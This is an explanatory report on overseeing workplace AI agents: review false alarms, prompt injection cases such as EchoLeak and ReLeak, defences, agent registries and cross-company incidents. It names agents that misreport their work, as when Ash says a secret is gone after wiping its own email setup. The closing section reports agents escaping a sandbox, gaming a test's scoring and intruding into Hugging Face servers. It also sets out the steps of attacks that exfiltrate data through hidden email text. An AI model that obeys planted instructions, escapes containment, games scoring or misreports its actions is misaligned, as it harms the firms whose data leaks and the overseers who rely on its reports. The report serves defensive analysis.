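False alarms also make it hard to tell whether a check is useful. The payroll company Gusto reports that the automatic check blocked something in about 10 percent of its sessions, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one block. The figure would be more informative if Gusto also reported how many of the blocks were justified.

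How disruptive a false alarm is depends on who has to deal with it. Anthropic's system usually gives Claude the reason for a block, and Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm often leads only to another attempt. This works well in programming, where there are usually several ways to reach the same result. There are fewer alternatives when sending a customer an invoice, so a blocked email is more likely to end up with a person.

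If every alarm went to a person, the firm with 20,000 actions a day would have about 200 alarms to review instead of 20,000 requests. That is about one per employee, and at two minutes each they would take the whole firm less than seven hours a day. Automatic review can therefore be worth having even if 99 percent of its alarms are false.

The employees would still have to take the alarms seriously. In this example, each would see a justified alarm about once every 105 working days. Doctors have long had a similar problem with software that warns them about dangerous prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Some of those overrides were sensible, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one.

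### Reviewing outcomes and making actions reversible

In its February research, Anthropic argues that people need to be able to step in when it matters, but that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits." Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial reason to oppose such rules. But its later experiment supports the narrower point that asking people to approve many small requests uses their attention poorly.

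One alternative is to review finished work. The studio's agent could put each day's invoices in an outbox, and at four o'clock an employee could read a single list of customers, order numbers and totals. An invoice to a customer who has already paid is easier to notice on that list than in the day's sixtieth approval request. An ordinary program, which doesn't tire, could also compare every invoice with its order and list the mismatches.

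Larger firms may have to check only a sample of an agent's work, which is a good way to find repeated faults but can easily miss a single expensive one. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 invoices and 2 percent are wrong. A random sample of 50 has about a 64 percent chance of including at least one bad invoice, and a few days of sampling would almost certainly reveal the problem. If only one of the 1,000 is wrong, the sample has a 5 percent chance of including it.

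Firms can also make more actions reversible and reserve approval for those that aren't. Anthropic's check already follows this principle when it lets Claude edit files in a project without review. In an office, the equivalents are saving work as drafts, keeping old versions of documents, making deleted files recoverable for a month and delaying outgoing emails by an hour.

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents built on Claude, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. If that rate held for the firm with 20,000 requests a day, and only irreversible actions needed approval, its 200 employees would review 160 requests a day. At two minutes each, the reviews would take under five and a half hours in total, so people would have time to open the order and read it.

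However, a higher share of office agents' actions will probably be irreversible. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which an agent that chases invoices does routinely. Claude also classified each action separately, so it may have missed harm caused by several steps that each looked harmless.

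Holding actions for review takes away some of the benefit of having an agent. A customer who asks at nine why an invoice is wrong shouldn't have to wait for the four o'clock review. People can also only step in if they are watching, and a persistent agent may work at two in the morning. Some work is also harder to check than code, which programmers can run to see whether it works. Checking a contract summary may require reading the contract.

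An undo button also doesn't help until somebody notices the mistake. If an agent wrongly adds a $3 delivery charge to every invoice, the studio can refund each one, but customers may pay for months without complaining. Some effects also remain after the correction. The studio can cancel a mistaken demand for $4,000 and apologise, but the customer will still remember it, and the customer's bookkeeper may have spent an afternoon looking for a payment that had already gone through.

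## Attacks through the messages and files an agent reads

Approval gates and automatic review mostly guard against an agent's own mistakes. An outsider can also cause harm on purpose through *prompt injection*, which means giving the agent text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need a password or access to the firm's network, only a way to get the text to the agent, such as an email, a shared document or a web page.

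### Why a model may obey a stranger

When the design studio's agent checks for late payments, its software assembles a text that includes the developer's standing rules, the owner's instructions and any emails the agent has found. The model receives this text as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where an email starts and stops, but the labels are tokens too, and nothing forces the model to treat the words between them only as information. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content, wherever the content came from.

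Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no separate channel for data, and people use them because they can act on ordinary prose.

An attack on the studio would go roughly like this:

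1. An outsider sends an email that looks like a routine query. Part of it addresses the agent and not the staff, perhaps in lettering that people can't see.
2. During a regular check, the agent finds the email, and its software adds the message to the model's text.
3. The model treats the planted passage as part of its job and requests a tool call, such as forwarding a client's contract.
4. The connector forwards the contract, because the agent's credentials are valid.

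The agent has become a confused deputy, using the studio's access on behalf of someone who has none. The attack won't work every time, but a model's output varies from run to run, so an email that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
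- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

An agent can send information out without using email, by loading an image or opening a web page. Either action sends the address of the image or page to another computer, and an attacker who controls that computer can read anything the agent has written into the address.

An agent that chases invoices meets all three conditions from the start because it needs access to the accounts and the mailbox, reads messages from anyone who knows the studio's address, and writes to customers. Running all the time adds to the exposure. A persistent agent reads whatever arrives, at any hour, without a person choosing each document as a chatbot user does. An attacker whose first email fails can also send a different one the next day.

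The read-only access that dots have during unrequested work blocks the most obvious way to leak data, but an agent that can also browse the web can still leak it. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's deep research tool, which could read a user's Gmail and visit websites. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and open a web address containing what the tool found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the targeted firm's own computers might have held no trace of it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

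Willison's conditions cover only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out can still follow instructions in an email to delete files or mark a false invoice as approved.

### How one attack can last

A malicious document usually stops affecting a chatbot when the conversation ends, but a persistent agent may save part of it. Suppose an email tells the studio's agent that a paper supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent stores this as a fact. The owner later spots and deletes the email, but the note remains, and three weeks later the agent prepares a payment to the wrong account. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*.

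This kind of attack has already worked against a commercial product. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* describes CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in the consumer version of Copilot. The attack got past Copilot's safeguards by combining malicious links with false entries in its memory. Microsoft had fixed the flaws on its own servers by the time the news came out in August 2026.

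When several channels share one memory, as with Claude Tag, a false note taken from an email could affect work for people who never saw the email. A firm can reduce this risk by having the software record the source of each note and by requiring a person to approve anything from an outside email before it becomes a lasting rule. But agents also learn useful facts from customers' emails, such as that a client has a new bookkeeper, and approving every such note would add to someone's work.

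### EchoLeak and its successors

The best-known case is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world attack of this kind on a commercial language-model system that needed no click from the victim. An attacker sent an email to someone whose firm used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it followed the instructions inside, collected other private material and put it into a web address that the attacker could observe.

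Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it on its servers and said it knew of no attack on customers. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes the flaw as an extended version of attacks on a dozen earlier products. Developers had usually blocked those attacks by closing the particular route the data took, which left the model just as likely to follow planted instructions.

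The weakness of that approach became clear on 3 December 2026, when Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three more ways to steal data through Copilot without a click. Cato Networks, where Simonovich works, had bought Aim Security in the meantime. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports, all three start with an email the victim never opens. The victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot pulls in the email, and the data leaves by one of these routes:

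| How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|
| Copilot wrote it into the address of an image, and Microsoft's own Bing service fetched the image from the attacker's server | 15 November |
| Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software processed the file | 11 November |
| Copilot ran code that got around the limits of its sandbox and contacted an outside server | 17 September |

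Copilot had gained the ability to show images, write files and run code, and each of these created another way for data to leak. Two of the routes ran through Microsoft's own services, including Bing, which a firm that blocks unknown websites would still trust.

Cato sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when customers worry, but Microsoft did patch all three flaws. Cato said it knew of no victims. It had reported all three flaws to Microsoft by 20 August, so at least one route stayed open for twelve weeks after Microsoft learned of it.

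Another flaw, SearchLeak, required the user to click one link. It could expose emails, meeting details, company files and one-time login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). Varonis had chained three bugs together to create the attack. Microsoft has since mitigated the flaw.

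Researchers found all of these flaws, but criminals are trying the technique too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October the security company Barracuda found phishing emails that tried to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. On 22 October another company, Sublime Security, saw a campaign aimed at financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices for about $88,000, messages that seemed to come from the target's own chief executive, and an expiring 10 percent discount. An agent processing the email would also have read an instruction that was invisible on the screen.

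These emails show that somebody thinks the attack is worth trying, but they don't show that it has made anyone money. Adding hidden text to a fraud that already targets people takes almost no extra effort, so it can be worth including even if it rarely works.

### Twenty researchers try to break six agents

Outsiders can sometimes manipulate an agent with ordinary messages, without hidden text. In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six persistent agents their own email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual computer. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, and most of the attackers were other people who wrote to it.

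One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records listing senders and subject lines. Most of the records had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash sent him the full text of nine unrelated messages.

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner whose emails contained a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email instead, it supplied the email unredacted, including the number.

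In a third case, a researcher persuaded Ash to protect a secret by deleting an email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so it wiped its own email setup and said the secret was gone. The owner lost use of the agent's mail, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. A firm investigating an attack therefore can't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches, but they aimed to show that such failures were possible, not to measure how often they happen. They also record failed attempts, in which the agents refused to hand over their configuration files or help forge an email. The test conditions made attacks easier, because the agents could run any command and rewrite their own operating instructions, which the software fed back to the model on every turn. A firm using Claude Tag or Presence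 would give its agent much less access. The mistakes about whom to obey are still relevant to an office agent, since strangers can email it too.

### How often attacks succeed

Measured success rates for these attacks come from developers' own tests and public contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through outside content, in 41 scenarios involving tools, code and computer use. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3 percent) succeeded, including some against every model.

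Gray Swan, a security company, also runs a benchmark of especially strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports similar figures from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's tests from August.

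| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models | Public contest | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, 63% with 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating programs on a screen | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | VentureBeat |
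| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's tests with planted text | 2.9% to 3.8% | TechRepublic |

Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5 percent in one test and 63 percent in another, but the tests used different attacks and different numbers of tries. A single percentage in a sales document therefore means little without the type of attack and the number of tries.

The number of tries matters most for an agent that reads email all day, because an attacker can send 100 emails in a minute. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The actual figures rise more slowly, probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others.

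The zero attack success rate for coding is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over to office work. The same model failed far more often when it operated a computer through the screen, and additional safeguards only lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. Dots and similar agents work this way when they use a browser for supplier websites that have no connector.

Newer models are probably better at resisting these attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But dots no longer use Astra for everything, so a firm gets this protection only when Astra reads the email.

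Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that the company disclosed this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true if the model improved on one test and got worse on others.

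Outside testing is becoming more regular. Gray Swan had held six rounds of its public injection contest by August 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the main developers as partners, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). These rates don't measure a given firm's chance of suffering a breach, which also depends on who wants its data and what its agent can reach.

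### Defences and their costs

**Filters** scan incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. They are easy to add to an existing product, but Willison is deeply suspicious of vendors who advertise that theirs catch 95 percent of attacks, which he calls "very much a failing grade" in security. If each attack independently had a 5 percent chance of getting past a filter, someone who sent 20 versions would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one through. Microsoft's filter stopped none of the three ReLeak attacks.

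Attackers can also adjust to a filter once they know how it works. In 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tailored to each, and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A stricter filter would catch more attacks, but it would hold up legitimate mail such as "Please send the corrected invoice to my accountant", an instruction from an outsider that the studio wants its agent to follow.

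**Trained resistance** tries to teach the model itself to make that distinction. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red that practises finding successful attacks. When GPT-Red posed as a user trying to override GPT-5.6 Sol's rules, it succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time. The rate for instructions planted in content was roughly 75 times higher. Training has no obvious running cost and protects every customer at once, but it only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds. Too much of it would also make the model ignore legitimate information from outsiders, such as a customer's report of a wrong order number.

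**Limiting combinations** works even if the model falls for the attack. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from an email assistant much like the studio's. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injection, the rule allows an agent no more than two of three properties in one session: reading untrustworthy input, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. The studio would have to choose among these arrangements:

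- The agent reads customers' emails and the accounts, but an employee sends every reply.
- It reads and answers emails without access to the accounts.
- It uses the accounts to send reminders, but never reads what comes back.

None of them can do the whole job of reading the complaint, correcting the invoice and sending it. The first comes closest, but it brings back the approval queue.

Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a Meta diagram that labels any two properties together as "Safe", which is too strong. An agent that reads and answers strangers' emails but has no private data could still promise a customer a refund in the studio's name. Memory creates another gap, because the rule applies to each session separately. A session that only reads email and accounts could save a poisoned note, and a later session that never uses email could read the note and act on it, even though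 each session satisfies the rule. To close this gap, the software would have to treat any note that came from an email as untrustworthy input too.

**Separating the plan from the data** is the most ambitious defence. In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that does this with two models. Suppose the studio's owner asks the agent to correct an invoice using the order number from a customer's email.

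1. One model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts the order number, updates the invoice and sends it to the customer's address on file.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no tools, so a planted instruction can't make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call, it checks the firm's rules, which might forbid sending an invoice to an address that appeared only in an email.

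An attacker could still make the second model return a wrong order number, but couldn't add a step that forwards the client list. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks that includes email and banking, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

That is a modest drawback for predictable work. The harder problem is that somebody has to write the rules, and rules strict enough to help will sometimes make the agent stop and ask a person. CaMeL also writes its program from a request, but a persistent agent that looks for its own work reads the inbox before deciding what to do, so the emails shape the plan from the start. A firm could let such an agent suggest jobs freely and have an employee turn the good ones into requests, but then the agent wouldn't start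 that work by itself.

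## Keeping track of agents from many vendors

A firm can only protect agents it knows about. Take a 200-person company where managers use dots, engineers share Claude Tag in Slack, and the sales team has built agents in Salesforce. An accountant has also installed OpenClaw on a work laptop without telling anyone. Each developer has its own console and log. When someone reports a fake email about a supplier's bank account, the security team has to search three logs to find out which agents read it. The team won't check the accountant's agent, because it doesn't know the agent exists.

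An *agent registry* brings these agents into one inventory that records their owners, permissions and activity.

### How a registry works

The sales team's agent, which answers enquiries from new customers, would go through eight steps.

1. The registry discovers it by reading a list of agents from Salesforce. For agents on employees' computers, security software looks for programs it recognises.
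2. The agent gets its own identity in the company directory, so administrators can tell it apart from a person.
3. A named employee becomes its owner. If the owner leaves, somebody else has to take over the agent or shut it down.
4. The registry lists its permissions, such as reading customer records and sending email.
5. The registry collects records of its activity from Salesforce.
6. Software gives it a risk score, which might rise if it suddenly downloads thousands of customer records.
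7. If something looks wrong, an administrator suspends it by blocking its identity or stopping it in Salesforce.
8. When the sales team no longer needs it, an administrator deletes it and cancels its credentials.

An attacker can still use an idle agent's credentials until someone cancels them. Firms will be tempted to skip this last step because an idle agent causes no obvious trouble.

Suspending an agent's identity can also fail to stop it completely, because the block works only at systems that check that identity. If the agent has a password for a supplier's website, for example, it may be able to keep using the site until someone changes the password or stops the agent itself.

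### Microsoft Agent 365

Microsoft (2026) made Agent 365 generally available to commercial customers on 1 May, for $15 per user per month or as part of its Microsoft 365 E7 package. A firm needs a licence for each person who manages, sponsors or uses agents, however many agents there are. If 120 of a firm's 200 employees do so, it pays $1,800 a month. ChatGPT Business seats for the same people would cost $2,400 a month, billed annually, so overseeing agents can cost three-quarters as much as the seats for using them.

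To add another company's agents, an administrator chooses the platform and region, enters credentials and starts a sync. The June version of Microsoft's setup guide still listed scheduled syncs as a future feature, so an agent built after one sync would stay out of the registry until somebody ran another.

These connections need a lot of access. According to the guide, connecting to Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications, requires an account that can list, run and delete agents, and connecting to the data company Databricks requires administrator access to the workspace. An intruder who stole these credentials could delete a firm's agents on several platforms. In November Microsoft introduced connections that don't need stored keys, but only for supported platforms. An intruder can't steal a key that isn't stored, but these connections still need their permissions.

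Also in November, Microsoft began automatically giving agents from connected platforms an Entra Agent ID. Administrators can use the ID to apply access rules to an agent, assess its risk and revoke its access. Microsoft said the rollout would finish in December and named 11 platforms, including Salesforce, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service. Claude Tag isn't on the list, so the engineers' agent in Slack may not appear in the registry even after the firm connects Anthropic.

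| Part of Microsoft's system | Latest announced status |
|---|---|
| Managing agents that use an employee's access, or work in the background with their own | Generally available since 1 May |
| Managing agents that join a team's work with their own access | Public preview in May |
| Finding agents on employees' computers | Generally available since 29 October |
| Stopping malicious instructions to those agents | Preview on Windows in October |
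| Entra Agent ID for agents from other companies' platforms | Preview in November |
| Continuously updated risk score | Preview in November |

Microsoft warns in its setup guide that preview features "aren't meant for production use". Yet some of these are the features that a firm with agents from several vendors needs most, and that firm's agents are already in production use, writing to customers.

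Microsoft says the overview page of Agent 365 shows total registered agents, active users, connected platforms and hours of running time, along with risk signals. Like the figure of 50 million registered agents, these totals don't measure how much useful work the agents did.

### Agents that nobody registered

*Shadow AI* means consumer AI apps and agents that employees use without the IT department's knowledge or approval. Microsoft's security software, Defender, detects them from their activity on the firm's computers. It can detect more than 50 agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). In the accountant's case, the security team would see OpenClaw's version, the laptop it runs on, the user account it runs under, and any supported MCP servers the accountant had connected to it.

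Stopping these agents is harder than finding them. In August Microsoft (2026) listed seven kinds of shadow agent that its preview could detect, and OpenClaw was the only one that administrators could block. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) lists 23 other agents, mostly for programmers. Administrators could detect all 23 but block only seven, six of which were extensions for the code editor VS Code. They could block the Claude Code extension, for example, but not the standalone Claude Code program, so a programmer could still run the same agent.

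A firm can also use Intune, Microsoft's software for managing devices, to block a computer from company systems if it has an unwanted app. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026) explains that the block applies to the whole computer, even when the agent isn't running. The accountant might be unable to run payroll until OpenClaw was removed. The policy, which is in preview, also can't target editor extensions, standalone program files or npm packages, a common format for distributing command-line tools.

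Limiting what an agent can do is often more sensible than banning it. Windows 11 can now run an agent's task inside a container with limits the firm sets. For example, the firm could let an agent work on a project's files but keep it out of the folder that holds passwords. Windows enforces the limits, but the agent's developer has to support the feature. Microsoft is starting with the command-line versions of GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

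None of these tools would reliably find an agent that runs in the cloud. An employee could buy a $20 ChatGPT subscription at home and connect a dot to a work mailbox, leaving nothing on the work laptop for Defender to find. If the mailbox uses OAuth, though, the email service will record the permission the employee gave. So the list of apps with access to work accounts is probably the best place to look for personal agents.

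### Google's console and gateway

The console that Google introduced with its Gemini agent in December lets administrators "inspect, manage, or block every agent, owner, connector, skill, and plugin", according to Google's announcement, as quoted by KBY Technologies. Administrators can also monitor usage and spending in real time. The console works with either Google's identity system or Microsoft Entra ID, so a firm that keeps its staff directory with Microsoft doesn't have to build another one for Google's agents. As of 9 December, however, Entra support for team minis was "rolling out soon".

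Google's help pages also describe an older setting for agents' access to Workspace data. By default, agents can request access to any of this data. An administrator can turn this off and then allow agents one at a time after reviewing them. This is a good policy for a firm that doesn't know what its staff have connected, but the setting doesn't cover every plan. KBY Technologies couldn't confirm which setting governs the new Gemini agent on each plan, and recommends testing the switch on part of the organisation first.

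Google puts more emphasis than Microsoft on checking agents' actions as they happen. Its Agent Gateway sits between an agent and the systems it uses. *Google judges an agent's intent at runtime* (2026) describes Google's example of a customer-support agent handling a $149 order for a $29 docking station and a $120 software licence.

1. A filter called Model Armor screens each message first. If it detects an attempt to override the agent's rules, it rejects the message before the model reads it.
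2. A customer politely asks for a refund on the licence. A second check compares the proposed refund with a rule written in ordinary English, which forbids refunds of more than $30 for opened digital goods, and refuses it.
3. The customer then requests eight refunds of $20 each. Every request passes the second check, but a third check adds them up and flags the total, which is $160, or $11 more than the entire order.

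The third check catches split refunds, which a review of any single action would miss. An administrator can then add a rule against them without changing the agent. But this is Google's own demonstration, and it includes no figures on how many firms use the gateway or how often it blocks honest customers. The gateway also can't check actions that don't pass through it, such as those OpenClaw takes on the accountant's laptop.

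Microsoft also offers some checks of this kind. Since May, customers have been able to use its network controls to restrict which websites certain agents can reach, including OpenClaw on employees' devices. The two companies differ partly in emphasis. Microsoft has published a longer list of outside platforms whose agents Agent 365 can bring into one registry, while Google has published a more detailed example of judging an agent's actions.

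### What the records leave out

On some connected platforms, Agent 365 shows what someone asked an agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. An investigator can learn from this what happened, but not necessarily why. The model may have written an explanation, but it can be wrong. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints to the answers of test questions, then checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the hints. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it only 25 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a firm still shouldn't treat an agent's explanation as a reliable record of why it acted.

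A registry also can't import records that a platform doesn't keep. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents. Ten provided detailed records of their actions and visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who had reached their limit. The index covers products available by the end of 2025, so it doesn't include dots, Duet or the new Gemini agent.

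Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that worked autonomously had none. Some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once, so an administrator who wanted to suspend one faulty sales agent would have to stop everyone else's agents too.

Even two complete logs can be hard to combine. Hinchcliffe points out that when Copilot changes a Salesforce record, a firm investigating a mistake needs evidence from both Microsoft and Salesforce. One log may show that Copilot requested an update at 10:02, while the other shows that the record changed three times that minute. OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, provides shared reference numbers for matching such entries, but both companies have to pass them on.

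Another weakness of the risk score is that developers publish so little about the safety of their agents. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was highest for business agents, at 66 percent, compared with 44 percent for chat agents. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

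A developer may have done tests that it hasn't published. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry but received substantive comments on only four agents. A firm about to sign a large contract has more influence than a group of academics and could ask for the missing results before signing.

### Should a seller of agents oversee its rivals?

Microsoft sells Copilot, Cowork and Autopilot, and also a system that monitors competing agents. Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2026), in *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class*, interpret the system's May launch as a sign that Microsoft wants to dominate this layer of business software.

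This gives Microsoft a conflict of interest in at least two ways. The registry can hold information about which rival agents a firm uses, how much they do and how often they succeed, which would help a salesperson trying to replace them with Copilot. The risk score could also influence which agents a firm keeps, and it could favor Microsoft's agents even if Microsoft doesn't rig it. If the software gets more detailed records from Microsoft's own agents, it may rate a rival agent as riskier simply because it has less information about it.

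Nair's list of local agents gives little sign of favouritism towards Microsoft's own agents. Administrators couldn't block Claude Code or Codex, but they couldn't block Microsoft Scout or Microsoft's GitHub Copilot app either. The extensions they could block included GitHub Copilot's and those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Whether an agent was an extension or a separate program seems to have mattered more than who made it. The list doesn't show whether the risk score also treats vendors alike.

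On the other hand, many firms already keep their staff directory in Entra. When the head of sales leaves, the firm closes that person's account there, and administrators can check the same directory for agents that need a new owner. An independent company's registry would have to copy these changes. If its copy were a week out of date, a former employee's agent could keep working for that week.

For a firm that already uses Entra, the convenience probably outweighs the conflict of interest, provided the firm takes some precautions. Its contract should say whether Microsoft's sales staff can use registry data, and the firm should ask how the risk score works. It should also keep its own copy of the logs and know how to stop each agent from the developer's console, in case Agent 365 is wrong or unavailable.

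Google has a similar conflict, since its console governs Claude models and outside agents alongside its own. A firm that wants a more independent supplier could manage identities through Okta, an identity company that doesn't sell competing office agents. Google's agent supports Okta sign-in. Okta still has a commercial interest in making agents look dangerous enough to need its software, but it has less reason to favour one developer's agents over another's.

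### Identifying agents across company borders

A registry works only within the firm that keeps it. Even if the café chain and its paper-cup supplier both had excellent registries, the supplier would see only a login by Priya and an order for 80,000 cups.

Few agents were easy to recognise when Staufer and colleagues compiled their index. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default to users or outside parties that the agent was AI. Seven had stable, published technical details that a website could use to identify them, while six used browser labels like Chrome's that made them look like human visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. A website could check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from OpenAI's agent, but could not tell from it who had authorised the request.

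Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a broader solution in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running instance of an AI system would have an ID that others could use to look up information such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The supplier could then see that an agent had placed the order for 80,000 cups, and phone the café chain before shipping them.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and a different group of colleagues, extends the idea to shared systems that would link actions to agents and their users, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair harm. One possibility is a standard way to reverse an agent's action. If the café chain and its supplier both supported this, the chain could automatically cancel the mistaken order within an agreed time, and neither firm would have to prove whose log was right.

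The main difficulty is getting people to use the IDs. A dishonest operator can leave the ID off, so IDs help only if suppliers refuse or limit agents without one, and a supplier that does this too early will turn away paying customers. IDs could also reveal more than necessary. A supplier doesn't need to know which other sites Priya's agent has visited, but if the agent used the same ID everywhere, companies could easily combine their records to find out.

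In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on part of this problem. In a concept paper, it proposes a project on records that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the person who authorized the agent, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. NIST would adapt existing standards such as OAuth instead of inventing new ones. Firms could adopt the result sooner because their systems already use OAuth, but the two firms would still have to agree on which parts of the record to share.

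The developers also cooperate through the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 to look after shared agent technology. Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents. Common ownership makes it harder for one company to change MCP to suit its own products, which matters because 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported MCP. The foundation isn't a regulator, and its members include the companies whose agents would need the IDs. The members could agree on a standard ID format, but a supplier would still have to decide whether to accept an order from an agent that didn't show an ID.

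## Incidents across company lines and who answers for them

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, discovered an intruder in its systems. The intruder was a group of OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face didn't yet know that. It replaced the affected credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

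A firm that receives a wrong order or a misdirected file from somebody else's agent can have the same trouble on a smaller scale, because it has to find out whose software was responsible before it can ask anyone to pay. The two best-documented cases of 2026 are only a partial guide to what dots or Duet might do, since both involved agents that OpenAI was training or testing, not workplace products.

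### Hugging Face

OpenAI had given the agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and expected them to stay in a sandbox without internet access. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the agents got out of the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises and went looking for them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, did some.

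The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, describe the motive slightly differently. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and METR found that about 700 joined the attack.

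Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an account on another company's storage platform and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal.

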